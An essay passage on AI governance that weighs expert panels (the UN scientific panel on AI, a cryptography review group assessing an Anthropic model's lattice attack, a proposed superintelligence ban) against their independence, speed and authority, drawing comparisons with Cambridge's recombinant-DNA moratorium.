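The UN panel comes closest to giving people outside the powerful countries a say in the choice. Its members come from every region and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Karachi shopkeeper's government has a vote in the General Assembly, which appointed the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the panel's difficult position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global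 Governance*. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

The UN appointed the panel to do strictly scientific, non-political work, but its members find it hard to keep to that. When the panel released its first report in July 2026, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). She may be right, but that is partly a judgment about companies and politics. People outside the panel have also questioned its independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments should discount the panel's reassurances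 about those companies a little, as they would those of any expert with a stake in the matter.

Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. If the panel agrees with the report, that is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The cryptographers had a much narrower question. Anthropic's model had found a new attack that a future quantum computer could use against some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation against the current American standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The group expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep moving to the newer encryption and to make individual schemes easy to replace.

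This is Christiano's division of labour working as it should. Hardly anyone disputed the aim, and Anthropic published the mathematics, so other cryptographers could check the panel's conclusion. But Anthropic had decided which cryptographers would see the results first. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the panel, although he said it was independent of the company. The panel's 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and its website did not explain how it would choose what to review or whether it had any formal authority, as Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

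The superintelligence statement gives scientists a power that none of the panels has. By disagreeing, they could keep the ban in place even if the public wanted to lift it, though they could not lift it alone. Companies can otherwise carry on building while scientists disagree, but under the ban they would have to wait for a consensus. The statement leaves open who would count as a scientist and how broad the consensus would have to be. Because opinion is so divided, whoever settled those details would largely decide how long the ban lasted. A legislature could avoid handing them that power by keeping the right to repeal the ban.

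### Whether panels can act in time

A laboratory might accept all this and still say that panels are too slow for a danger that grows from month to month. The UN panel itself warned that governments may not get clear evidence until they can no longer make use of it. But the record is better than the objection suggests:

- The cryptographers published their assessment on 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic had shared its results with several of them. They used AI models to help estimate the cost of the attack.
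- The UN panel published its preliminary report just under four months after its first meeting. The whole process took about ten months from the resolution, and for roughly six of those the panel had not yet met.
- The International AI Safety Report produced an interim version six months after the Bletchley summit and a full one eight months later.
- In Cambridge, the council voted for a moratorium two weeks after its first hearing, and had a law about eight months after that hearing.

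Each of these would fit within Yudkowsky's two-year deadline. The cryptographers were quickest because they had a precise question and proofs to examine, so we can't infer from their two weeks how long it would take to assess a claim that AI will escape control. A standing panel would at least save the months the UN spent setting one up.

Speed can also do harm. The cryptographers' panel announced itself before its statement was ready, and people took its existence as a sign that something terrible had happened, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026).

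Cambridge's example suggests a way to combine quick action with careful thought. Sullivan gave the board two months, as The Harvard Crimson reported at the time, but it took about five. The overrun created no extra danger, because the council had already stopped the riskier experiments and extended the moratorium while the board worked. A legislature could similarly let an official suspend a dangerous training run for a few weeks while a panel examined the evidence, within the limits any emergency power needs. Halting AI would cost far more than delaying some experiments at two universities, so keeping to the time limit would matter more.

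The charge of weakness is harder to answer. The Cambridge board's advice had force because the council could turn it into law. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none ever passed. Distillations attributes this largely to lobbying by scientists and new evidence that the risks were small. The failure did little harm because that evidence was right. AI companies could lobby just as effectively against rules on a real danger.

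None of the panels on AI can make a company stop training, and giving a panel the final say would bring back expert rule. A country could instead give a commissioner the power to suspend training, require her to answer a panel's warnings in public, and let the courts and the legislature overrule her. No such post exists for the whole world. The UN panel reports to a dialogue where governments can discuss its findings but don't have to act on them.
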